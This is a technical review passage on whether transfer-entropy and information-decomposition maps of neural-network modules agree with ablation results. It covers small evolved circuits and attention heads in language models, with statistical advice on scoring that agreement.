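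In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) suggest treating the replacement value as a dose. They used pairs of true and false statements and adjusted one or two important neurons in each of four language models. A dose of +1 leaves a neuron at its normal value, −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement, and 0 sets it halfway between the two. Zero ablation and mean ablation each correspond to different doses on different prompts, so averaging either method's effects across prompts mixes weak and strong interventions. Testing each connection at several doses shows whether the ranking of connections depends on the dose.

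### Modules that cover for one another

When two modules carry the same information, ablating either one alone may have little effect. Shapley values address this by removing modules in many combinations. If $v(S)$ is the network's performance when only the modules in $S$ are intact, the Shapley value of module $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_R \big[v(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}) - v(S_i(R))\big]$$

where $R$ runs over all orders in which one could restore the $n$ modules, and $S_i(R)$ contains the modules restored before $i$. The formula averages what $i$ adds when it is restored first, last and at every point in between.

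In the OR gate, whichever source comes back second gets credit only for the errors that remain:

| Replacement | Errors with one source cut | Errors with both cut | Shapley value of each source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 25 points |
| Fair coin flips | 25% | 50% | 25 points |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25 points |

The Shapley value is the same in every row because the sources are interchangeable and cutting both always causes a 50-point drop. In most networks, the Shapley value would depend on the replacement.

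The same averaging works for TE. The analyst estimates how much information a source adds given every possible group of other sources, then averages over the orders in which sources can be added. Each source of the OR gate and of the exclusive-or then gets 0.5 bits, halfway between its pairwise and conditional TE. This averaged map is the natural one to compare with Shapley values from ablation, although a shared driver can still create false entries in it.

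### Lesions of a game-playing network

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, applied both approaches to a network that an evolutionary algorithm had designed to play Space Invaders. The network had 19 neurons and 51 connections and scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. They first removed each neuron and connection one at a time, with 512 trials of 16 games each. They then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, which required about 70,000 combinations of lesions.

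Cutting neuron 0's connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut, but removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections, including that one, had almost no effect.

Neuron 0 represented the action "do nothing". An input neuron excited it, and its self-connection inhibited it. Cutting only the self-connection made neuron 0 overactive, and the player froze. Cutting the exciting input as well restored performance, because there was no longer that excitation to counteract.

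Neuron 0 ranked first among the neurons by Shapley value. Its self-connection had a high positive value, and the exciting connection had a negative one. Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions produce biased rankings, which is fair for their purpose. But the network played well without neuron 0, whose high Shapley value comes from combinations in which other parts were also missing. TE describes the intact network, so a low TE from neuron 0 wouldn't necessarily be wrong. An analyst should therefore report the results of single lesions as well as Shapley values.

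Cutting the self-connection was disastrous because it suppressed the neuron, which doesn't show that the neuron stored anything. A test of storage therefore needs a new AIS estimate rather than a game score.

Fakhar and Hilgetag point out that repeating the analysis with each neuron's activity as the outcome gives the contribution of every neuron to every other. Fakhar, Hadaeghi and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks*, did this for a simulated human brain, using about 7 billion combinations of lesions. The result has the same form as a module map. A map of eight modules needs far fewer combinations. Each target has seven possible sources, which gives 128 combinations of cuts per target and 1,024 in total, few enough to run them all.

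### The limits of ablating attention heads

Language models have many more parts that compensate for one another. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "John gave a drink to" with the right name. Three attention heads write that name to the output. Removing all three changed the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing all eleven together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

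Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head in the intact model. If the two have identical recordings, TE cannot distinguish them either. They therefore measure how much the effect of ablating each head increases once the three main heads have been ablated. This measure scored 0.941 at identifying the known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model.

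Ahmad and colleagues explain compensation differently. They think the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the ablated one, and that removing it ends that opposition. The contributions of 68 of 81 downstream components changed reliably and roughly linearly with the dose, and 52 of those 68 components were opponents. The distinction matters for a module map because an opponent is active in the intact network and can have positive TE, while a dormant backup may not show up at all.

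Whether an attention head helps or hinders a task can depend on which other heads are active. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) trained gates that scaled the output of every head in four Llama 3 models to improve task performance, and repeated the training from ten random starts. Across all tasks, 84.0% of heads helped or hindered in at least one run. On grammar tasks, about 70% of heads helped in at least one run, but no more than 1.5% helped in all ten. Roles were more stable in mathematics, where 18% to 38% of heads helped in every run.

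In models that answer questions about images, ablating a single attention head may show almost nothing. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, blocked the flow of image information through one head at a time. In 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's score. They then ablated many random groups of heads and fitted a linear regression to the results. The regression explained more than 77% of the variance on average in each of the ten models they tested. Regression takes less compute than Shapley analysis, but it assumes that the heads' effects roughly add up.

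A large ablation effect also doesn't show what information a head carries. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found five heads in a Qwen model whose removal damaged calculations with clock times much more than other tasks. Restoring the leading head's normal activity on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Copying that head's activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt made the addition answer more likely. But copying it from another subtraction prompt raised the likelihood slightly more, so the head was probably supplying general context rather than an instruction to add. Likewise, agreement between TE and ablation would show that one module affects another, but not what information it sends.

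### Scoring the agreement

The main score is the rank correlation between the transfer entropies and the effects of cutting the same connections. The analyst should fix the estimator, history lengths, delays and pass mark before running any ablations, because it is otherwise easy to keep adjusting the transfer entropy map until it agrees with the ablation results.

Eight modules give 56 ordered pairs, but the pairs aren't independent because each module appears in 14 of them. One unusually active module can raise many TEs and ablation effects at once. If the pairs were independent, a rank correlation of about 0.26 would be significant at the 5% level. With only eight independent observations, the threshold would be about 0.74. A better test shuffles the module labels of the map, moving each module's row and column together, and recomputes the correlation each time. Eight modules have 40,320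 possible orders, so a computer can try them all. Training several networks from different random starts and scoring each separately gives even stronger evidence.

It also helps to compute the correlation separately for each target. A target whose next state is very uncertain can have high TE from every source, so a high overall correlation may only reflect which targets vary most.

**Cheap predictors.** TE is worth its cost only if it predicts ablation effects better than simpler quantities do:

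- **Connection weight.** In the simulated brain of Fakhar, Hadaeghi and colleagues, weight alone correlated at 0.95 with a region's influence on its direct neighbours. It can also fail badly. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, found almost no correlation between the size of a neuron's weights and its Shapley value in digit classifiers that were just large enough for the task and trained without a penalty on large weights.
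- **Activity variance.** A module that varies more has more to transmit. But Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, found a nearly silent unit with a large contribution in a small recurrent network.
- **Plain correlation.** If the correlation between the source's current value and the target's next one predicts ablation effects equally well, conditioning on the target's past has added nothing useful.
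- **Depth.** TE and ablation effects may both rise or fall from early layers to late ones, which would make them agree even if TE said nothing about individual connections.

The analyst should also test weight and source variance together as a predictor of the ablation's effect. In a linear network, when a source is replaced with an independent draw, the mean squared change in the target is twice the squared weight times the source's variance. TE cannot improve on that prediction of the raw change, so it can only add predictive value where the network is nonlinear.

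A partial rank correlation measures what TE adds to another predictor. Suppose TE correlates with the ablation effects at 0.6, which sounds respectable, but weight correlates with them at 0.8 and with TE at 0.7. The partial correlation is then

$$\frac{0.6 - 0.7\times 0.8}{\sqrt{(1-0.7^2)(1-0.8^2)}} \approx 0.09$$

so TE adds almost nothing that weight didn't already provide.

The analyst should also cut the connections with the highest TE together and compare the damage with that from cutting random sets of the same size in the same layers. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removing five random heads lowered the score on the maths problems by about 6 points, while removing the chosen five lowered it by 40.6. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, the gap under mean ablation was much smaller, with an average drop of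 7.88% for the chosen units and 5.82% for random ones.

Gong and colleagues used a stricter control. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the real three heads in depth, in damage to task performance and in how far they shifted the model's output. Removing these sets exposed the known backups no better than chance.

Comparing an ablation with ablations of random sets doesn't show whether its effect is specific. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared the damage from ablating the heads and larger blocks important for one task with the damage from ablating those important for other tasks. Ablating a task's own set did only 0.7 percentage points more damage than ablating other tasks' sets under one method of choosing components, and 5.4 points more under another. The equivalent check for a module map is to test whether cutting a high-TE connection changes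 its own target more than it changes others.

**Held-out inputs and repeatability.** The ablations should use different inputs from the map, or both may reflect the same chance patterns in the data. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* chose components on 1,000 examples and tested them on 200 others. The analyst should also repeat each measurement on separate halves of its data. If the two maps correlate at 0.8 and the two sets of ablation effects at 0.9, the correlation between map and ablation effects would be only about 0.85 even if the underlying quantities matched perfectly.

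The whole procedure should first run on a control network whose wiring is known, with about as many modules and time steps as the trained one. If the sources are random and independent, and the target's history contains only direct causes, transfer entropy should equal the effect of a cut. If the two differ by more than the estimation error, the results from the trained network can't be interpreted.

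If the control network passes, the map fails as a guide to ablation in the trained network when, on held-out inputs, any of the following happens:

- the rank correlation is no higher than shuffled module labels usually produce;
- TE adds nothing to the best cheap predictor;
- cutting the connections with the highest TE does no more damage than cutting matched random ones.

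## Tests in small networks with known wiring

In a small enough network, an analyst can list every real influence between neurons and check a map of transfer entropy (TE) against the list. In the closest published test, TE detected most of the real influences but produced even more false positives. That test compared TE with the wiring, not with ablation. The small-network studies that did compare an information measure with ablation used measures other than TE.

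### Transfer entropy against the wiring

In *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019) evolved small networks called Markov Brains. Each network has 16 binary neurons, and logic gates with two inputs and one output set the neurons' next states. For each of two tasks, they evolved 100 populations for 10,000 generations and kept one of the best networks from each population.

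In the motion task, the network received signals from two sensors at two successive moments and had to distinguish between movement in one direction, movement in the other, and no movement. In the sound task, it had to identify which of five directions a sound came from, using the difference in arrival time at two sensors. Evolution produced 98 perfect motion circuits and 71 perfect sound circuits.

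Tehrani-Saleh and Adami recorded every neuron in all possible trials, computed TE between each pair of neurons with $k = l = 1$, and counted any value above zero as a link. To find the real influences, they used a table of the network's 65,536 possible states to express each neuron's next state as a logical function of all 16 neurons. This excluded neurons that feed into a gate but never change its result.

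| Average per circuit | Motion detection | Sound localization |
|---|---|---|
| Real influences that TE found | 13.1 | 21.5 |
| Real influences that TE missed | about 5.7 | about 5.1 |
| False links | 15.2 | 34.4 |
| Share of real influences found | 69.8% | 80.9% |
| False-alarm rate | 6.4% | 15.0% |
| Share of reported links that were real | 46% | 38% |

The false-alarm rates look low because they are shares of the pairs with no influence, which far outnumbered the real influences. The counts and rates imply 256 pairs per circuit, of which about 19 or 27 were real influences. In the motion circuits, a link that TE reported was still about six times as likely to be real as a random pair, and in the sound circuits it was about four times as likely. Since 256 is 16 × 16, the total seems to include each neuron's influence on itself. For those pairs, the study's measure is the same as AIS with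 $k = 1$.

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami attribute the missed influences to gates that hide the effect of a single input, especially exclusive-or gates. They suggest that periodic signals can cause false links, including some that run backwards through the circuit. Their one-step history length may also have contributed. They consider one step optimal because the network's next state depends only on its current one. That is true of the whole network but not of a single neuron, so some of a neuron's own memory may have been counted as transfer. They also didn't condition on other neurons, so shared inputs could have added false links.

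Some of the influences that TE misses may not be errors. A neuron counts as a real influence if it can change the target in any of the 65,536 states, but a working circuit may never reach the states where it does. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami acknowledge that even a complete set of inputs need not produce every pattern of activity. Ablating a connection that matters only in unreached states would have no effect during the task, so ablation would agree with TE even though the wiring shows an influence.

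### What each type of gate predicts

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami also calculated the TE from each input of every possible two-input gate when the inputs are independent and fair. The gates' logic also determines the conditional TE and the effect of an ablation, which the last two columns below add:

| Gate | Pairwise TE from an input it uses | TE given the other input | Output changes if a coin flip replaces the input |
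|---|---|---|---|
| Copies or inverts one input | 1 | 1 | 50% of steps |
| AND, OR and their variants | 0.31 | 0.50 | 25% of steps |
| Exclusive-or and its inverse | 0 | 1 | 50% of steps |

Pairwise TE ranks copying above AND, as ablation does, but it wrongly ranks exclusive-or last instead of tying it with copying for first. Conditional TE ranks all three as ablation does.

They then added up the pairwise values over each circuit's essential gates, those whose removal lowered performance. By this count, TE would capture 3.31 of 4.64 bits in the average motion circuit and 3.95 of 6.34 bits in the average sound circuit. TE should therefore have detected a smaller share of the influences in the sound circuits than in the motion circuits, but in the recordings it detected a larger share.

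One reason is that the test on recordings counted any positive TE as a success, so an AND gate passed even though pairwise TE captures only part of the information. Another is that inputs inside a working circuit may be biased or correlated. If one input of an XOR gate is 1 only 10% of the time and the other is a fair coin flip, the TE from the fair input is 0.53 bits instead of zero. The paper calls its estimate of the missing information a lower bound, but in a case like this the amount missing is smaller than the estimate.

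The study's only ablation was removing gates. On average, 5.23 of 7.92 gates were essential in the motion circuits and 7.13 of 9.14 in the sound circuits. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami used these results to decide which gates to include in the calculation. They did not report whether removing a gate did more damage when the transfer entropy through it was high, although they had the circuits and recordings needed to check.

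### A circuit that misleads the map in both directions

The networks in *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks* (Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2021) include a clear case where pairwise TE would both miss real influences and report a false one. These were also Markov Brains. Each received a random bit at every step and had to output the bits from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8 steps earlier, all at once. Of 250 evolutionary runs, 100 produced a perfect network.

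In one perfect network, the 8-step output was the exclusive-or of two memory neurons. The first held a past input bit, and the second held the exclusive-or of that bit and the bit before it. Combining the two cancels the later bit and leaves the earlier one, which is the correct output. This is a roundabout way to delay a signal by a step, but Bohm and colleagues found that such circuits were not rare.

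Neither memory neuron alone carries any information about the output, so the pairwise TE from each is zero. Yet replacing either one with random bits would make the output wrong half the time. The 7-step output always matches the next value of the 8-step output, so the TE from the first to the second is one full bit in every perfect network, even if no connection runs between them in that direction.

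The greedy search described earlier could fail here too. It could choose the 7-step output first and would then stop, because that output leaves no uncertainty about the target. Excluding sources that the wiring rules out would remove this false link, but the search would still miss the two memory neurons, as it does with any exclusive-or of fair, independent inputs.

Bohm and colleagues instead look for the smallest set of neurons that together predict the target perfectly. This method finds the two memory neurons because it tests them as a pair. It isn't a form of TE, because it doesn't condition on the target's past. Redundancy can still make its result ambiguous. In a network that evolved to catch falling blocks, two different sets of neurons each predicted the same memory neuron perfectly late in the task. The wiring allowed both, so it didn't show which set was responsible. A direct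 test would be to ablate, during that phase, the neurons that belong to only one of the sets.

They also counted the arrows in each network's diagram of information flow and compared the count with how much random mutations harmed performance. Among networks that caught blocks perfectly, those with more arrows lost more performance on average, both for Markov Brains and for recurrent neural networks. So an information measure can predict how fragile a whole network is. But the comparison is between networks, so it doesn't show whether the strongest arrows within a network matter most.

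### Dense recurrent networks

In networks with many weak connections, TE may not match the wiring. In *Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer*, Hintze and Adami (2022) describe one of their earlier experiments with recurrent networks. The TE between two nodes did not correlate with the importance of the weight between them, whether backpropagation or evolution had trained the network. They found this odd because TE had resembled the wiring in Markov Brains.

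Connection density may explain the difference. On average, a neuron in the Markov Brains above depended on only one or two neurons. In a fully connected layer of 16 nodes, each node receives input from all 16, so each input usually contributes only a small part. Zheng gave a similar reason why pairwise TE failed in balanced spiking networks. But a large weight doesn't guarantee a large ablation effect, so this result alone doesn't show that TE and ablation would disagree.

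Hintze and Adami then measured TE between groups of nodes instead of pairs. They trained 50 networks by backpropagation and 50 by evolution to recognise eight kinds of block from a few time steps of input. The two sets of networks had similar weight distributions, but transfer was more concentrated in small groups of nodes in the evolved networks, which were also more robust to changes in their weights.

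The small amount of recorded data limits what can be concluded from TE between large groups. The 24 input sequences of four steps each give at most 96 transitions between states, while seven binary nodes already have 128 possible joint states. The state of a large group can therefore nearly identify the input sequence and the time step, which makes the rest of the network predictable whether or not the group affects it. The link between concentrated transfer and robustness comes from comparing two training methods, so it doesn't show that disrupting the groups with the highest TE does the most damage.

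### Relay information against knockouts

Two studies compare a different information measure directly with ablation. Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, define relay information as the information that a network's input, its output and a group of hidden nodes all share, given the state of the remaining hidden nodes:

$$I_R = I(X_{\text{in}};\, X_{\text{out}};\, Y_R \mid Y_0)$$

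Here $X_{\text{in}}$ is the correct label of the input, $X_{\text{out}}$ is the network's answer, $Y_R$ is the group and $Y_0$ is the rest of the hidden layer. Relay information measures a group's role in the whole task. It is not transfer entropy, which concerns one module's next state, because it has no time steps and does not condition on any node's past.

Tests of the measure used two networks that recognised handwritten digits, each with 20 hidden nodes. The ordinary network learned all ten digits together. The composite network consisted of ten sub-networks, each with two hidden nodes and trained separately to recognise a single digit, so it was known in advance which nodes should matter for which digit.

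They computed relay information for every possible group of hidden nodes, about a million in each network, and set groups to zero to measure the loss of accuracy. Larger groups tend to carry more information and to cause a greater loss when removed, so they fitted a regression that predicted the loss from both relay information and group size. The regression explained at least 75% of the variance in the composite network and at least 45% in the ordinary one, and relay information was a stronger predictor than size.

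The regression also included group size, so relay information alone may explain less than these figures suggest. The million groups all come from the same 20 nodes, so they are far from independent. The difference between the networks is more informative. Agreement was stronger in the network where each digit had its own nodes. In the ordinary network, information about each digit was spread over many nodes, so removing an informative node from the group often lost little information because other nodes carried it too.

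Hintze and Adami warn that knockouts can mislead, because redundancy can hide a node's role and adding noise to a node that has no function can still disrupt the output. They cite earlier studies in which information measures and knockouts disagreed.

In *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025) extended the method to networks with memory. They trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs, each with 12 recurrent nodes. GRUs and LSTMs have gates that control what the network stores. One task was to remember three bits, and the other was to report the size, direction and brightness of a moving block. The networks answered after a delay of one to five steps. They trained 20 networks to at least 98% accuracy for each combination of network type, task and delay setting.

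Once all the input had arrived, Hintze and colleagues ranked the nodes by relay information about each item separately. They then set groups of nodes to zero, starting with all 12 and ending with only the most informative one. In all three types of network and both tasks, knocking out the nodes that ranked highest for one item reduced accuracy on that item more than on the other two. This is good evidence that the ranking is specific to each item, although they present the results as average accuracy curves and give no correlation between relay information and loss of accuracy.

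The timing of a knockout can matter too. In GRUs and LSTMs, information about an item settled in particular nodes after about three steps. In plain recurrent networks trained with one fixed delay, it kept moving from node to node. In such a network, a knockout may miss the information if it targets nodes that held it a few steps earlier, and single-node AIS may be low even though the network as a whole retains the item.

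### Lesions against activity and connections

Two studies of echo state networks, whose recurrent connections stay fixed during training, lesioned many combinations of units but did not compare the results with TE. In the 2024 study mentioned earlier, Fakhar and colleagues trained a 36-unit network to continue a chaotic time series. They calculated each unit's Shapley value at every time step, so its contribution can be compared with its activity over time.

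The correlation between activity and contribution was positive for some units, negative for others and close to zero for the rest. Three units with very similar activity had very different contributions. Part of the difference came from the output layer, because contributions varied more for units with large output weights. This pattern recurred in 50 runs with different random seeds.

TE may not separate those three units either, since it can't distinguish sources with identical recordings.

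A network's wiring doesn't always predict the effects of lesions. In *Causal Influences Decouple From Their Underlying Network Structure In Echo State Networks*, Fakhar, Hadaeghi and Hilgetag (2022) used lesions to measure the influence of each node on every other node. In a well-tuned network, these influences were largely independent of the direct connections, because many effects passed through other nodes. The influences followed the wiring when the network had the same connections but poorly chosen settings.

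In a well-tuned recurrent network, a map that matches the wiring perfectly could still differ from the lesion results if the analyst silences whole nodes instead of cutting single connections.

### Lesions of a microprocessor

Lesions can be hard to interpret even in a system that engineers understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. They removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 affected only one or two games.

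These transistors carry out basic operations such as addition, so we learn little about what a particular one does from whether a game needs it. It would be a mistake to conclude that some of them are specifically for Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. For a module map, this is another reason to measure the change in the target's next state instead of the change in task performance.

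They also used Granger causality to estimate connections from the chip's activity. They judged each method by whether it led to the kind of understanding an engineer has of the chip, and concluded that none did. That test is much harder than checking whether lesions agree with estimated connections, so failing it doesn't show that the two would disagree.

*Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011) discusses a more direct failure of Granger causality. Kispersky and colleagues found that the mechanisms that keep a neural circuit working when its properties change also prevent Granger causality from reliably inferring its connections. The same mechanisms can hide the effect of an ablation, so a circuit that tolerates damage well is hard to study with either method.

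### Which circuits produced agreement

Agreement was best in circuits whose parts carried different information. Relay information predicted knockout damage better in the composite digit network, which was built this way, than in the ordinary network. TE also works well for gates that copy a single input. In the Markov Brains, it detected most of the real influences, but more than half of the links in its map were false.

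Agreement was weaker or absent when many nodes carried the same information, when each node contributed only a little, or when an effect required two sources acting together. Trained networks often spread information over many nodes, as the ordinary digit network did, so agreement in them is probably weaker than in the composite network.

The Markov Brains would suit the missing comparison well, because 169 perfect circuits with 256 pairs each give only 43,264 possible influences to test. An analyst could cut each connection and count how often the target's next state changes. Comparing these counts with pairwise and conditional TE would show how many of the false links disappear with conditioning, and how many of the missed influences have no effect during the task.

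## Tests in large language models

No published study appears to have computed TE or AIS between the modules of a transformer and checked the values by ablation. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) came closest in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They scored attention heads and experts in several language models with a related information measure. Removing the highest-scoring modules first changed the models' output more than removing modules in random order. Whether this result supports a module map depends on how the measure relates to TE and AIS, and on whether the scores do more than identify the middle layers.

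### Splitting joint information into sixteen parts

The measure comes from integrated information decomposition, which Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*. TE and AIS each concern the next state of one module. The decomposition starts from all the information that two modules' joint present state gives about their joint next state:

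$$I(X_t, Y_t;\; X_{t+1}, Y_{t+1})$$

A piece of this information can now be redundant, unique to $X$, unique to $Y$ or synergistic. It can take any of these four forms at the next step, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 parts. For example, information that is unique to $X$ now and unique to $Y$ at the next step has moved from $X$ to $Y$.

With one step of history, TE and AIS are each the sum of four parts. The rows below give the form in the present and the columns the form at the next step:

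| | Redundant | Unique to $X$ | Unique to $Y$ | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Redundant** | AIS of $X$, AIS of $Y$ | AIS of $X$ | AIS of $Y$ | neither |
| **Unique to $X$** | AIS of $X$, TE $X\to Y$ | AIS of $X$ | TE $X\to Y$ | neither |
| **Unique to $Y$** | AIS of $Y$, TE $Y\to X$ | TE $Y\to X$ | AIS of $Y$ | neither |
| **Synergistic** | TE $X\to Y$, TE $Y\to X$ | TE $Y\to X$ | TE $X\to Y$ | neither |

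Neither measure covers the last column, because information that only the pair carries can't be detected in one module's next state. Mediano and colleagues give an example with two modules that each hold a fair coin flip. At every step both values are redrawn at random, with the constraint that they agree if the previous two agreed and differ otherwise. Neither module's next value is predictable, so every TE and AIS is zero, yet the pair carries one bit from each step to the next.

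Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used two of the sixteen parts, persistent synergy, which is synergistic at both steps, and persistent redundancy, which is redundant at both. Persistent redundancy counts towards the AIS of both modules, but persistent synergy does not count towards any value in a module map. Neither is part of TE, so even perfect agreement between these scores and ablation would not validate any TE value.

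### Recording and scoring the heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues had models generate 100 tokens for each of 60 short prompts, ten in each of six categories that ranged from correcting grammar to writing about emotions. They recorded the norm of every attention head's output at each generated token, so the time steps were tokens, not layers. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, they recorded experts instead of heads.

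They computed synergy and redundancy for every pair of heads, averaged them over prompts, and then averaged each head's values over all its partners. They ranked the heads on each quantity and subtracted one rank from the other. A high result means that a head's interactions are mostly synergistic by this measure.

In models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, the middle layers ranked as the most synergistic and the early and late layers as the most redundant. Pythia-1B, which has public snapshots from throughout its training, lacked this pattern at the start and developed it gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

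### Removing the high-scoring heads

In the first intervention, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues progressively removed heads or experts, either in order of decreasing synergy or in one of five random orders. At each token, they measured the divergence between the intact and ablated models' predictions for the next token. Both models received the text that the intact model had generated, so early differences could not build up. In all four models tested, removing the most synergistic modules first caused greater divergence than removing modules in random order.

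The second intervention used MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the weights of the 25% most synergistic heads, less when they disturbed random heads, and least when they disturbed the most redundant ones. They give the accuracies only in a chart. The MATH result is better evidence that the model got worse, because a larger divergence only means that the output changed. MATH also tests the ranking on problems quite unlike the 60 prompts.

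However, the ranking puts middle-layer heads first, while a random selection takes heads from every layer. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues describe the comparison heads only as random and don't mention matching them by layer. The experiment may therefore show that middle layers matter more, whatever their synergy. The clustering of the selected heads may also matter. Some layers could lose most of their attention heads, whereas removing a random quarter of all heads leaves about three quarters in each layer.

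Other evidence on depth is mixed. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite studies that removed middle layers with little loss of performance, which would make depth an unlikely explanation. But *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* reports that skipping a middle layer tends to disturb later layers more than skipping an outer one. Closeness between heads can't fully explain the results, because the redundant heads also cluster, at the two ends of the model, and disturbing them did the least damage.

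*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, from a separate group, is also the closest thing to a replication. It uses the same norms and the same two parts, recorded while models solved ten school maths problems. In five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, accuracy fell fastest when the most synergistic heads were removed first and slowest when the most redundant were, with random removal in between. The ablations excluded the first and last layers, which rules out the most obvious effect of depth, but the random heads were again not matched by layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, synergistic and redundant heads alternated more from layer to layer, yet the three removal orders ranked the same way, which is some evidence that depth isn't the whole explanation.

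Matching the random heads by layer can fail when the chosen set is large. Wang found this when ablating 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B. The set included more than half the heads in 17 layers, so those layers had too few other heads for a separate control. The matched control had to share 222 heads with the set, and ablating it removed 90.5% of the model's gain from seeing text repeated. A simpler solution is to rank the heads within each layer, then compare ablating the more synergistic half of every layer with ablating the other half. Both sets would then have the same number of heads in each layer.

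### What a high score measures

Two heads can have high persistent synergy without interacting. For example, if two unconnected binary modules each repeat their last value with probability 0.7, each has an AIS of 0.12 bits, and the TE is zero in both directions. Their persistent redundancy is zero, but their persistent synergy is 0.24 bits. If the second module is instead an exact copy of the first, the persistent synergy is zero and the persistent redundancy is 0.12 bits.

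This happens because the usual rules for redundancy treat the smaller of two amounts of information as shared, even when the modules provide information about different things. Here, each unconnected module provides 0.12 bits about the pair's next state, so 0.12 bits count as shared. To keep the total right, the calculation then adds 0.12 bits to the synergy, once for the present state and once for the next. The synergy is therefore 0.24 bits, and four of the other parts come out negative. Under minimum mutual information, the simpler of these rules, the persistent synergy of any two unconnected modules is twice the smaller AIS.

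Middle-layer heads may therefore rank as synergistic because each has its own slow pattern, and outer-layer heads as redundant because they duplicate one another. This could also explain the ablation results without any joint processing, since a head with no duplicate is harder to replace. The explanation is also consistent with the absence of the difference between layers before training, because training could produce the separate slow patterns.

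A surrogate test could pair one attention head's time series from one response with another head's series from a different response. The persistent synergy that remained would show how much comes from each head's separate memory or from features common to all responses. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report no such test.

The redundancy rule they used is also unclear. Their methods section gives the rule of Williams and Beer, which takes the smaller of the sources' contributions for each value of the target and then averages. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe the same study as using minimum mutual information, which averages each source's contributions first and then takes the smaller average. Suppose a target takes three values equally often, one source shows only whether the target has the first value, and another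 shows only whether it has the third. Their synergy is 0.33 bits by the first rule and 0.67 bits by the second.

The results probably come from the minimum mutual information rule, since Rosas is an author of both papers and the replication used that rule, with public software, for the decomposition. Both rules give 0.24 bits for the two unconnected modules, so switching rules would not remove that problem.

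The parts of TE also seem less robust than TE itself. Mediano and colleagues analysed recordings of heart rate and breathing, and found that the TE from breathing to heart rate came mostly from information that went from synergistic to unique. *DIPHINE* (Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues, 2026) used a neural estimator on the same database and found that information going from synergistic to redundant dominated. But both studies found more TE from breathing to heart rate than in reverse.

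Persistent synergy is the hardest of the sixteen parts to estimate. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues prove that, under minimum mutual information, it combines the errors of four or six estimates, while persistent redundancy has the error of only one. In their tests on pairs of one-dimensional time series, with 100,000 time points for training, the average error was about 0.001 for persistent redundancy and 0.018 to 0.036 for persistent synergy. A response of 100 tokens gives only 99 steps. Averaging over prompts and partners removes much of the random error but not the bias from short recordings. That bias may differ between heads whose activity changes quickly and those whose activity changes slowly.

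Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that using the norm is a simplification. They measured it before applying the matrix that writes the output into the residual stream, so a large norm doesn't necessarily mean a large contribution to later layers. An expert produces output only for the tokens that the model routes to it, so its series probably contains many zeros, and its score may mostly reflect routing.

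The scores cover only pairs of heads, so they miss information that three or more heads carry only together. Averaging a head's scores over all its partners can also hide strong interactions with just a few of them.

### Training the high-scoring heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also tested whether training synergistic heads improves a model more than training other heads. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, updating only the most synergistic half of the heads, the most redundant half or a random half. They ran each version five times and took the best checkpoint from the second half of each run.

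Training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy on MATH. The advantage had a Hedges' $g$ of about 1.4 over random heads and about 5.0 over redundant heads. Hedges' $g$ is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs, corrected for small samples. With five runs on each side, a $g$ of 1.4 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 2.8, so the advantage over random heads is barely detectable.

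The advantage over redundant heads is much clearer, but a large $g$ doesn't necessarily mean a large gain. If accuracy typically varied by half a percentage point between runs, a $g$ of 5.0 would be a gain of 2.5 points. Depth could again explain the advantage, because the redundant half comes mainly from the outer layers.

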